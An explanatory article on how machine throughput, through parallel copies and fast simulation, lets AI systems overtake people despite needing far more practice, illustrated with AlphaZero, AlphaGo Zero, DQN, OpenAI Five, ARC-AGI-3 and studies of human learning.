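# How machine throughput affects the speed at which AI surpasses humans

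## What throughput is and how it sets learning time

Throughput is the number of practice attempts a learner completes in a given period of calendar time. It affects how fast AI will overtake people because machines usually need much more practice than people to learn the same task. But a program can practise in thousands of copies at once, day and night, often in a simulation that runs faster than real time. So a machine can learn far less efficiently than a person and still become better sooner.

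A trial is one attempt that yields feedback, such as a game of Go, a robot's fall, a marked exam answer or a laboratory experiment. Sample efficiency is how few trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Many machines that have overtaken people learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. The score can be just a win or a loss at the end of a game.

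Trials take little effort in a simulator, a program that computes what would follow from an action, because nobody has to reset physical equipment, such as a robot that has fallen over. In games, self-play also removes the need to find an opponent. The system plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and it can learn from both sides of each game.

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly by training three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk or a mechanical finger spin an object. PPO learns only from experience its current behaviour has just produced, then discards it. SAC stores old experience and learns from it again, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of how the task behaves and plans with it. SAC and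 TD-MPC2 generally did better than PPO for the same number of steps of experience, but PPO often reached a good level in less time because it gathered experience from 2,048 simulated environments at once.

SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran in a single environment, their standard set-up, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three algorithms would win with equal numbers of environments. SAC and TD-MPC2 also kept an advantage in final score on some tasks. The comparison does show that learners can rank differently by sample efficiency than by learning time, and that parallel practice is enough to cause the difference.

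### The basic relation

The time a training run takes is the number of trials it needs divided by the rate at which it completes them:

T = N / R, where R = p / d

Here N is the number of trials needed, R is throughput, p is the number of trials running in parallel and d is how long each one lasts.

Suppose a person needs 1,000 trials to learn a game and plays 10 a day, so learning takes 100 days. A machine needs 100,000 trials but completes 1,000,000 a day, so it learns the game in 2.4 hours. The machine needs 100 times as many trials but completes them 100,000 times as fast, so it learns 1,000 times faster. More generally, a machine learns sooner than a person whenever its advantage in throughput is larger than its disadvantage in sample efficiency.

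If a trial lasts one minute, a single copy working round the clock completes 1,440 trials a day, so the developer needs about 700 copies to reach a million. If the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, about 70 copies are enough. Extra copies and shorter trials are interchangeable in the formula, but in practice they have different limits. Adding hardware increases the number of copies, but it doesn't shorten a physical trial, because a real robot takes the same time to fall however many robots there are.

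The relation also assumes that N stays fixed however many trials run in parallel. Past some point, raising p raises N as well, because copies practising at the same time all have the same partly learned skill, and none can use what the others discover until the next update.

It also assumes that the learner can process trials as fast as they arrive. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a trade-off between how few trials a method needs and how quickly it can process them. Methods that build a model of their environment tend to be the most sample-efficient, but each update takes a lot of computation. Evolutionary methods, which try many variants and keep the better ones, need enormous numbers of interactions but are easy to spread over many processors. A designer can therefore often raise R by accepting a higher N, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources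 each trial takes.

And N may not exist at all. If a method stops improving below the level in question, no throughput will rescue it.

N means little without a specified level. In games, the usual measure of level is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which only differences matter. The odds that the stronger player wins are 10^(lead / 400), so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and a 200-point lead means about three to one, or roughly a 75% chance of winning. The human range is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human in a domain.

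*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives ratings for successive versions of AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind. The version that beat the European professional Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play alone, reached 5,185 after 40 days of training, far above the human range. Its lead of 1,446 points over the Lee Sedol version implies odds of about 4,000 to one that it would win a game between them.

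### Training-run time, field time and running speed

T, the training-run time, is how long one run takes once somebody has worked out the method. Field time is the calendar time researchers take to move the best machine from one level of skill to another, including all the time spent on failed ideas and waiting for better chips.

In Go, field time was several thousand times as long as the training time of a single system. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in three days, and by then it could beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to none, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. Its successor, AlphaZero, needed only hours. The field took more than 30 years to get from the level of human beginners to that of the best players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first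 Go program to 1968, finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, and estimates that they passed the best humans in 2017. AI Impacts, the research group that published her estimate, gives around 50 years for the same progress in chess.

Her end date requires some inference. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, but three games are weak evidence that it was stronger. In October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about eight to one. Odds multiply on the Elo scale, so the October version would be the favourite against Ke Jie if the May version could have won more than about 11% of its games against him. It probably could have, since it had just beaten him.

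The formula T = N / R does not account for the 30 years. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes what happened during them. Go programs stayed at around strong amateur level for years. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples possible continuations of a game, whereas older programs tried to examine every move. By 2013, graphics processors were powerful enough for a neural network to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo combined the two approaches and beat Lee Sedol in 2016, when experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. Throughput played a part, since slow hardware had held neural networks back, but the delay was mostly due to the lack of a suitable method, and N does not measure how long it takes to invent one.

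Training-run time and field time can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by 20% a year since 2010, doubling about every four years. Over the same period, AI progressed rapidly and computing power grew fast. Developers seem to have used the extra power for bigger runs instead of finishing runs of the old size sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs today can take three months or more.

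How fast a finished system works is a separate matter. The research organisation METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking what AI systems can do, that AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer actions, since an agent can often write code in one go that a person would build up in stages.

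That page's headline measure, the time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. A two-hour horizon means that the system should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the system itself may finish them in twenty minutes. People misread the horizon as a running speed often enough that one of the measure's main authors wrote a correction for METR (2026).

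A finished system can also be copied, whereas every human expert has to be trained from scratch. The machine goes through its N trials once, and its owner can then run as many copies as the hardware will hold. Even if training is slow, copying can therefore produce experts very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

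Much of the disagreement about how quickly AI overtakes people comes from confusing these measures. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), for example, uses several of them at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long argued that AI capability could rise very abruptly. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and, as Yudkowsky recalled it, gave more weight to accumulated knowledge of each domain than to a system's basic design. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his own side because it had become superhuman in three days, computer Go had gone from posing no real challenge to professionals to far surpassing them in two years, and people had needed centuries to learn the game.

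The three days are the length of a training run. The two years are the field's progress during its fastest stretch, after programs had taken decades to climb from beginner to strong amateur. The centuries are the time a whole culture took to build up its theory of Go; a single player needs years. Comparing the three days with the centuries is partly fair, because AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and had to find for itself much of what generations of players had found. But the comparison leaves out the decades of research that produced the learner. Comparing half a century of computer Go with the same centuries would use equally good figures and give a much smaller ratio.

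Slow progress over past decades is field time, the time spent looking for a method that works, and it is little evidence of how quickly AI will improve once a method is found. If that method carries over to a neighbouring task, the wait there may be a single training run. The wait for a task with no known method will be at least as long as a training run, and usually much longer.

### The part that does not speed up

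Training runs are one component of field time, and faster trials shorten only that component. The arithmetic comes from computer engineering, where Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes ten months, nine of them spent on trials and one on building the simulator and checking the results. A thousandfold increase in throughput cuts the nine months to about six and a half hours. The project still takes a month and six and a half hours, so it runs only about 9.9 times faster. A millionfold increase would bring the speedup to just under 10, and no further increase in throughput could raise it past 10. Halving the month spent on building and checking would then nearly double the overall speedup.

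This is why a long training run can limit how fast AI improves. If each new generation of AI needs a fresh three-month run and must wait for the one before, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly the researchers or their machines think. Chan and colleagues list such slow processes among the frictions that could hold back AI-driven research. They also mention workarounds, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main run, and say there is a lack of direct evidence on how much the slow processes matter.

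The weak point of Amdahl's law is that it assumes a fixed job. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems, so the parallel part of the work grows with the number of processors. His assumption often fits better when a developer wants the strongest possible system by a given date. Amdahl's limit still applies to the question of how soon AI will reach a particular level of skill, because that job is fixed.

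### What counts as surpassing people

A machine might surpass the average person at a task, the best person, or the best person on every variation of the task. These milestones can be years apart. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used an image classification test that allows five guesses at a picture's category. Computers took over 14 years to match an untrained human and another 3 to match a trained one.

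Formal scales also draw the line in different places. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, in which a system is competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert at the 90th and virtuoso at the 99th. Comparing systems with skilled adults, rather than all adults, makes each level harder to reach. In Go, for example, the median serious player is much harder to beat than the median adult, who does not play at all.

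Superintelligence also requires breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines "artificial general intelligence" as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" as one that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo is not a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. The paper predicts that the first generally capable system will be superhuman at many tasks on the day it arrives, so "human level" will describe it poorly. METR likewise calls AI capabilities "jagged" relative to people's, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

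Each of these standards gives a different N in the formula. Beating the best person on every variation requires the largest N, because the learner has to practise on the variations too, unless its skill carries over to them without extra practice. Hamed and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they varied the masses, frictions and limb lengths in their simulated tasks. Broader training ranges exposed the learners to more conditions, but also made the learning problem harder and left less practice for each condition. The broadest ranges did not consistently produce the best performers.

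## How much practice people and machines need

Sample efficiency is easiest to measure in games, because a game has a clear start and finish. People need anywhere from a minute of practice for a simple video game to decades for Go. Machines that start from nothing have usually needed hundreds or thousands of times as much practice as people. Systems that draw on earlier training now need far less than those that start from nothing.

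### Human and machine practice side by side

Chess players are usually considered masters once they reach an Elo rating of 2,200. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their playing lives, then used old rating lists to find when the stronger players had reached 2,200. The 34 masters included in the average had spent 11,053 hours on chess by that point.

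Among the chess masters in Gobet and Campitelli's study, the fastest took 3,016 hours of practice to reach that level and the slowest took 23,608. Some other players had practiced for more than 25,000 hours and still weren't masters. People remember their practice hours imperfectly, but Gobet and Campitelli think it very unlikely that measurement error alone explains an eightfold spread. So there is no single human N for chess mastery, and some people may never reach it however much they practice. Players who started young also tended to have higher ratings than those who started later, even with the same total practice.

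Masters spent about 6,700 of the 11,053 hours practicing with other people, including in tournaments, and the rest studying alone. If a typical master had spent all the shared hours playing one-hour games, they would have played about 6,700 games. With ten-minute games, they would have played about 40,000. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games to learn chess, although it finished far above master level.

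*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives a rough estimate that Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, had played around 50,000 games in his life, about five a day for 27 years. AlphaGo began with 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts, then played 30 million games against itself. DeepMind repeated the training several times before the match with Lee, so the version that beat him had learned from 100 million games or more, at least 2,000 times his total.

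That ratio overstates Lee's efficiency a little, because professionals also learn by solving set problems and studying other people's games. The ratio also shrank quickly. AlphaGo Zero needed only about 5 million games, roughly 100 times Lee's total, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat him.

In video games, people practice for minutes or hours. DQN, a neural network that DeepMind presented in 2015, learned 49 Atari games. It played each game for the equivalent of 924 hours, while the professional tester who provided the human scores practiced each for about two hours. DQN also stored its experience and replayed each moment about eight times. With nearly 500 times as much play, it matched or beat the tester on 29 of the games.

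Frostbite was one of DQN's failures. The player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes, which takes planning, and after 924 hours DQN scored less than a tenth of what the human tester did. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but one of them was still at 46% after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average within 20 minutes. This was an informal test with only two people, but the difference is so large that a controlled experiment would be unlikely to reverse it.

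*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison of people and machines on the same games. The researchers used a language model to write small browser games, many of them copies of well-known ones. They had 20 people play eight of the games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. They then trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, from scratch on the same games to see how much experience each needed to match the average human score.

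The amount of practice the two algorithms needed varied widely between games. In a copy of Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps, PPO reached the human average after about 1 million steps and IMPALA never learned the game. In CoinRun, a platform game, IMPALA reached the human average after 81 million steps and PPO didn't reach it. In two of the eight games, Caveflyer and VVVVVV, neither algorithm reached it. If the games ran at 60 frames a second, 100 seconds of human play would be 6,000 steps, so PPO would have needed about 170 times as many steps as people in Flappy Bird, and IMPALA 13,500 times as many in CoinRun.

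Truong and colleagues present this to illustrate what their software can do, and they didn't tune the algorithms to each game. Some of the 20 people had probably played Flappy Bird before. The target is also low because it is the average score of people still finding out what the game is.

Even so, a large N took the machines little time. At the average training speeds that Truong and colleagues report for a computer with four high-end graphics processors, PPO gets through a million steps in about 15 seconds and IMPALA gets through 81 million in about four minutes. At those speeds, the machine would have caught up in Flappy Bird before the person had finished playing, but the speed did not help in Caveflyer or VVVVVV.

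### Why people need so few trials

People already know a lot when they start a new game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much this knowledge helps by changing a game so that players couldn't use it. The original was a simple platform game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids flames to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses and other inputs. A reinforcement-learning system designed to seek out unfamiliar situations needed about 4 million.

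The researchers then redrew the game with meaningless textures. Another forty people took twice as long and used about 6,500 inputs. The machine still needed about 4 million, because it had started both versions with no prior knowledge of ladders or flames.

Dubey and colleagues used a second, larger game to get a finer breakdown. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door without touching spikes or an enemy. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and rules, hid a different kind of visual information in each, and had 120 new people play each one.

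| What the picture hid | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces the player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What each object is and where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the above | 20 | 40 |

Each death ends an attempt, so the number of trials rose from about four to about 41. In the last version players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. The true effect is probably larger than tenfold, because many people gave up before finishing, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and those who remained still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

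General knowledge mattered more than specific facts. Hiding what a key or a spike looks like hurt players' performance less than also hiding which parts of the screen were objects. Lake and colleagues trace such knowledge to infancy. By about two months, babies expect objects to persist, hold together and not pass through each other. Infants also come to understand that other people have goals, so a child who watches someone play can work out what the character is trying to get and avoid.

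A factor of ten is still far less than the gap of more than a thousandfold in the simpler game, so visual knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. The numbers can't be compared exactly, because the two games are different and the larger one was too hard for the algorithms of the time.

People also learn how a game works, not just which button to press. Lake and colleagues illustrate this by changing the aim of Frostbite. Someone who knows the game can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, collect as many fish as possible, or finish each level at the last possible moment. DQN learned only how much each action was worth for the normal score, so a new aim would have required retraining. Practice at one task therefore helps a person with many others, and N for the next task can be close to zero.

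People who know how a game works can also practise it in their heads. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, using 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the participants. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe with larger boards, extra opening moves or altered aims, such as a rule that completing a line loses. More than 1,000 people took part in the experiments. In one, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and, without having played a move, estimated how likely the game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player.

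The researchers compared these estimates with those of several computer models that play a game against themselves a few times and count the results. The best match was a model that looks only one move ahead and plays about six games. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers, almost exactly as much as when half of the participants' answers were used to predict the other half's. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65%, and one that played randomly accounted for 47%. People's estimates were also reasonably accurate. They accounted for 62% of the variation in the correct values for the 78 games where the researchers could calculate them.

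Beginners seem to get something useful from imagining a handful of shallow games before the first real trial. A good fit doesn't prove that anyone really plays six games in their head, though, and the games all involve putting pieces on a grid, which everyone has done before. The benefit is also far short of mastery, which still took the chess players thousands of hours.

Finally, people can learn from what others tell them. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played video games made of plain coloured squares, so they had to discover what each colour did. Each person played five of the ten games with a limited number of lives. A third learned from experience alone, a third read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice from a computer program. Human advice cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25.

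Advice helped most in games with obscure rules or many dangers. In four of the games, warnings reduced deaths by 37% to 67%. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, since reading about a movement can't replace practising it. And 11% of the messages contained mistakes. One player who had read that some harmless green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average.

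### Machines that learn from few trials

A machine can also have prior knowledge, a model of the game and instruction. Colas and colleagues built a program with all three, and it solved all ten of their games within ten lives, while the median person solved nine.

The program starts with a vocabulary of possible rules, such as "touching yellow kills you" or "the player wins when all the green squares are gone". It keeps 20 candidate rulebooks at a time and runs each as a small game to see which would have produced the events it has just observed. It then looks for actions that would earn points or whose outcomes differ between rulebooks. When it receives written advice, it uses a language model to judge which rulebooks would have led someone to write that message. Advice from people cut the program's median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25.

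A conventional deep reinforcement-learning system solved no levels in ten lives. An agent using Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, never solved more than one level of any game. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the researchers gave their program the vocabulary in which the games are written. Five kinds of object still allow more than 10^20 possible rulebooks, so the program had much to learn. But its low N depended on people first narrowing the problem, and each of its trials took far more computation.

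Researchers have also made learning from limited practice a goal. One milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, is a system that outperforms human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge.

The standard Atari test with limited practice, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. The human tester whose scores were compared with DQN's had roughly the same amount of practice. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it. Its median score across the games was 109% of the human tester's, with about 500 times less play than DQN had used. Two years later BBF reached human-level performance without planning, by using a larger network and training on its limited experience many more times.

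So the gap that looked large in 2015 had closed on a typical Atari game by 2021, but not on all of them. A median above 100% can include games on which the system did badly, and two hours is generous for games that people can pick up in minutes. The human tester was also a professional with two hours' practice, not the best player in the world.

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, is a stricter test. Its interactive puzzle games have no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so a system that finds the solution only after many wasted actions loses most of the credit.

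When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). All three scores are for games that the foundation keeps private.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember). That harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI, while the 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness. The difference is therefore due to better memory management, not progress over time. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing developers' models because the standard harness treats them all alike.

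Counting only actions inside a new game, a machine can now come close to human sample efficiency, at least with memory software that suits it. That is a big change in six months. But the score excludes the computation the system does between actions and everything it learned before the game began. Developers can also train their models on similar puzzles, so the games may be less unfamiliar to the machine than to a person.

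Earlier training explains why PlayTrain and ARC-AGI-3 can give such different impressions, in the same year, of how much practice machines need. PPO and IMPALA started untrained and needed up to 81 million steps to match 100 seconds of human play. Astra, which had already had a vast amount of training, needed few actions.

### Words heard and tokens read

A language model's earlier training also involves a huge amount of practice. The model mostly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, which provides the correct answer each time. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token.

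Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt and colleagues' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023). Qwen3's training text therefore contained at least 270,000 times as many words as a child needs to hear. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 200,000 years to read it.

Comparing a child and a model by word count is misleading in two ways. A child who has heard 100 million words can talk, but can't write software or answer questions on tax law in a hundred languages, and much of the model's training text went towards abilities like these. The child also sees, touches and does things, and gets replies from people who adapt what they say, and a word count doesn't include those experiences.

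The BabyLM competition examined how many more words machines need than children do to learn language. Its organisers limited entrants to 100 million words or fewer and tested their models on grammar and simple comprehension. The winning entries did better on those tests than some models trained on trillions of words, so a machine doesn't need trillions of words to learn a good deal of grammar. It may well need them for the broad knowledge that makes large models useful, and nobody has produced anything close to a current frontier model using only as many words as a child encounters.

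### Counting evolution and culture

One objection to all these comparisons is that people don't start from zero either. A person playing Frostbite has decades of experience with objects and other games, a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a great deal of knowledge inherited from their culture. If all of that counted as practice, people might look like the less efficient learners.

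Lake and colleagues agree that people begin with far more than DQN did, and argue that a machine needs a comparable starting point, wherever it comes from, to learn as quickly as a person. In 2016 they doubted that more training data alone would supply one. The evidence at the time supported them. A network that had already learned 13 Atari games could play a new one for 1 or 2 million frames and reach scores that would otherwise have taken 4 or 5 million. But a million frames is more than four and a half hours of play, and people could reach the same scores in a few minutes.

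The result was similar for handwriting. In one test, people made errors about 4% of the time when recognising a new character they had seen once. Neural networks that had first trained on five alphabets made errors 23% of the time, and with six times as much training they still made two or three times as many errors as people.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against that doubt, since much of those systems' quick learning comes from training on enormous amounts of data. They don't refute it entirely, because Lake and colleagues also argued that the design of the networks might have to change, and it has changed a great deal since 2016.

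Evolution's trials are hard to count, and any one person can inherit only a limited amount from them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The genome can't contain chess openings or English vocabulary. People must inherit mostly a capacity to learn certain kinds of things quickly, along with some basic expectations about the world. If evolution's trials count as practice for people, then the failed designs researchers tried before finding a working network should count as practice for machines.

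Culture is easier to quantify. Suppose that, over the centuries, a million serious Go players each played 10,000 games. Since each game has two players, that makes 5 billion games, 50 times as many as AlphaGo learned from and 1,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero needed. By this count, AlphaGo Zero was much more sample-efficient than the whole human tradition of Go. But most of those games taught nothing to anyone except the two people playing, so 5 billion overstates how much practice the tradition depended on.

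Which trials to count depends on the question. A comparison of two ways of learning from nothing has to include evolution and culture. For predicting how long it will take to learn the next task, N should include only future trials, because neither the person nor the machine has to repeat the earlier ones. The time a person spends absorbing culture still counts, and the chess figures already include it in the 4,325 hours that the average master spent studying alone.

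By the second standard, N for a machine depends heavily on how closely the new task resembles its earlier training. A few trials may be enough for a closely related task, but when there is almost no resemblance, the machine's situation is closer to that of PPO and IMPALA, and its trainers have to find a way to supply millions of trials.

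## How simulation and parallel copies multiply practice

Developers can raise throughput by making each trial shorter or by running more trials at once. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, gained about equally from both when it learned chess. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, gained only from running more games at once, because each of its practice games ran slower than a game between people.

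### How AlphaZero practises

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts with a neural network set to random values:

1. The network takes a position on the board and produces a probability for every possible move, along with a forecast of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
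2. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. Along the way it favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good forecasts, or that the search has tried less often.
3. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. Some added noise makes it try unusual moves too.
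4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
5. Separate chips adjust the network, using batches of 4,096 positions from these games.
6. New games use the adjusted network.

For each position, the adjustment in step 5 reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's actual result and v is the network's forecast, so the first term shrinks as forecasts improve. πₐ is the share of the search's attempts that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move. The middle term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those shares. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ, and c sets how strongly.

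The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess immediately what took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. Training also adjusts the network's forecasts of who will win to match the results of finished games. A trial here is a whole game, because most of the 800 simulations end in the network's own forecast and add no outside feedback.

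### AlphaZero's throughput

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and only 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. Chess training took 9 hours. In that time the system played 44 million games, or about 1,360 a second, spending 40 milliseconds on each move.

A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, counting both players' moves, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). At 40 milliseconds a move, AlphaZero finished a game in about 3.2 seconds, so around 4,300 games were in progress at any moment, or a little under one per chip. Its Go training took 34 hours and covered 21 million games, or about 170 a second. At 200 milliseconds a move and 150 moves a game, about 5,100 games ran at once.

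A person who played four-hour games without stopping would finish six a day and need 20,000 years to play the 44 million games AlphaZero played in training. AlphaZero's rate was about 20 million times as high because each game was 4,500 times shorter and 4,300 games ran at once. With only the shorter games or only the parallel ones, training would have taken about four and a half years, which is impractically slow.

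The ratio of 20 million is for a person playing four-hour games. For someone playing ten-minute games, it falls to about 800,000. That is still far larger than AlphaZero's disadvantage in sample efficiency, since it was hundreds or thousands of times less sample-efficient than a human chess master.

Running the network took nearly all of the 40 milliseconds, because a chess or Go engine needs only nanoseconds to carry out a step of the game, according to OpenAI (2018). DeepMind could have shortened the games further by running fewer simulations per move, but the search would then have found worse moves for the network to learn from.

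The 64 learning chips roughly kept pace with the 5,000 playing chips. They processed 700,000 batches, or 2.9 billion positions, while the games produced about 3.5 billion. If the learning chips had been much slower, extra games would have piled up without speeding up training.

### When AlphaZero overtook the best players

AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours and about 19 million games. It overtook Elmo, the champion shogi program, in under 2 hours. In Go, it took 8 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

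AlphaZero must have overtaken the best human chess players before it overtook Stockfish. Computers had been beating world champions since 1997, and programs had kept improving for another 20 years, so Stockfish was well above the human range. In shogi and Go, programs had passed the best humans only recently, so the programs AlphaZero had to beat were closer to human level.

The crossing times come from games at one second a move, but AlphaZero also beat Stockfish at one minute a move. After the full 9 hours of chess training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

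AlphaGo Zero, the earlier program that learned only Go, played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. It overtook AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. At a steady rate, it would have played about 2.5 million games by then. AlphaZero had played about 5 million when it overtook AlphaGo Lee.

AlphaGo Zero was about twice as sample-efficient as AlphaZero, but took more than four times as long. Part of its efficiency came from Go's symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change who is winning, so DeepMind could turn every position into eight for training. AlphaZero didn't use this trick, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction.

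AlphaGo Zero also searched more deeply than AlphaZero, running 1,600 simulations and taking about 0.4 seconds per move, according to 2024 lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, a US college. AlphaZero spent half as long on each move and ran four or five times as many games at once, so it played about nine times as many games a second.

The size of AlphaZero's lead over AlphaGo Zero in training time is uncertain. A year after the original paper, DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero took 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, not 8, but still gave about 4 hours for chess and 2 for shogi. The two Go figures presumably come from different training runs. If 30 hours is the better figure, AlphaZero was only slightly faster than AlphaGo Zero.

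### OpenAI Five and games that ran at half speed

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so players have to infer what their opponents are doing.

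OpenAI couldn't make Dota games as short as AlphaZero's. The game's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code and take milliseconds to run for each thirtieth of a second of play. OpenAI ran the practice games at about half of normal speed, which let a computer run slightly more than twice as many at once. This raised total throughput, even though each game took about twice as long.

OpenAI (2019) reports that the system gained about 45,000 years of Dota experience over ten months. Training was active for 180 days of that period and produced an average of 250 years of experience a day. The games ran at half speed, so about 180,000 had to run at once to reach that rate. OpenAI used between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores to run them, along with up to 1,440 graphics chips to choose the actions and up to 1,536 to update the network.

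OpenAI Five practised about 91,000 times as fast as a person playing without a pause. This advantage came entirely from running parallel copies, which also made up for each game taking twice as long as a human one.

Unlike AlphaZero's three-second games, some of OpenAI's practice games took up to two hours, and the network had changed a great deal by the time they ended. At first, OpenAI's machines sent in each game only after it had finished, so the data could be several hours old and thousands of updates out of date, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. The researchers then had the machines send in 34-second pieces of unfinished games about once a minute. The system could learn from these pieces because it received points for progress during a game and could estimate how well the rest would go.

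Berner and colleagues estimate that training up to the world-champion match used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second. The estimate includes only the updates to the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Choosing actions and running the game each made up another 30%, so simulation was a major expense for Dota, whereas it cost almost nothing for chess.

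### Results against people

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota's world championship. OpenAI kept training the same system until it had used eight times as much computation. From October on, it won all 12 of its recorded games against professional teams. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019.

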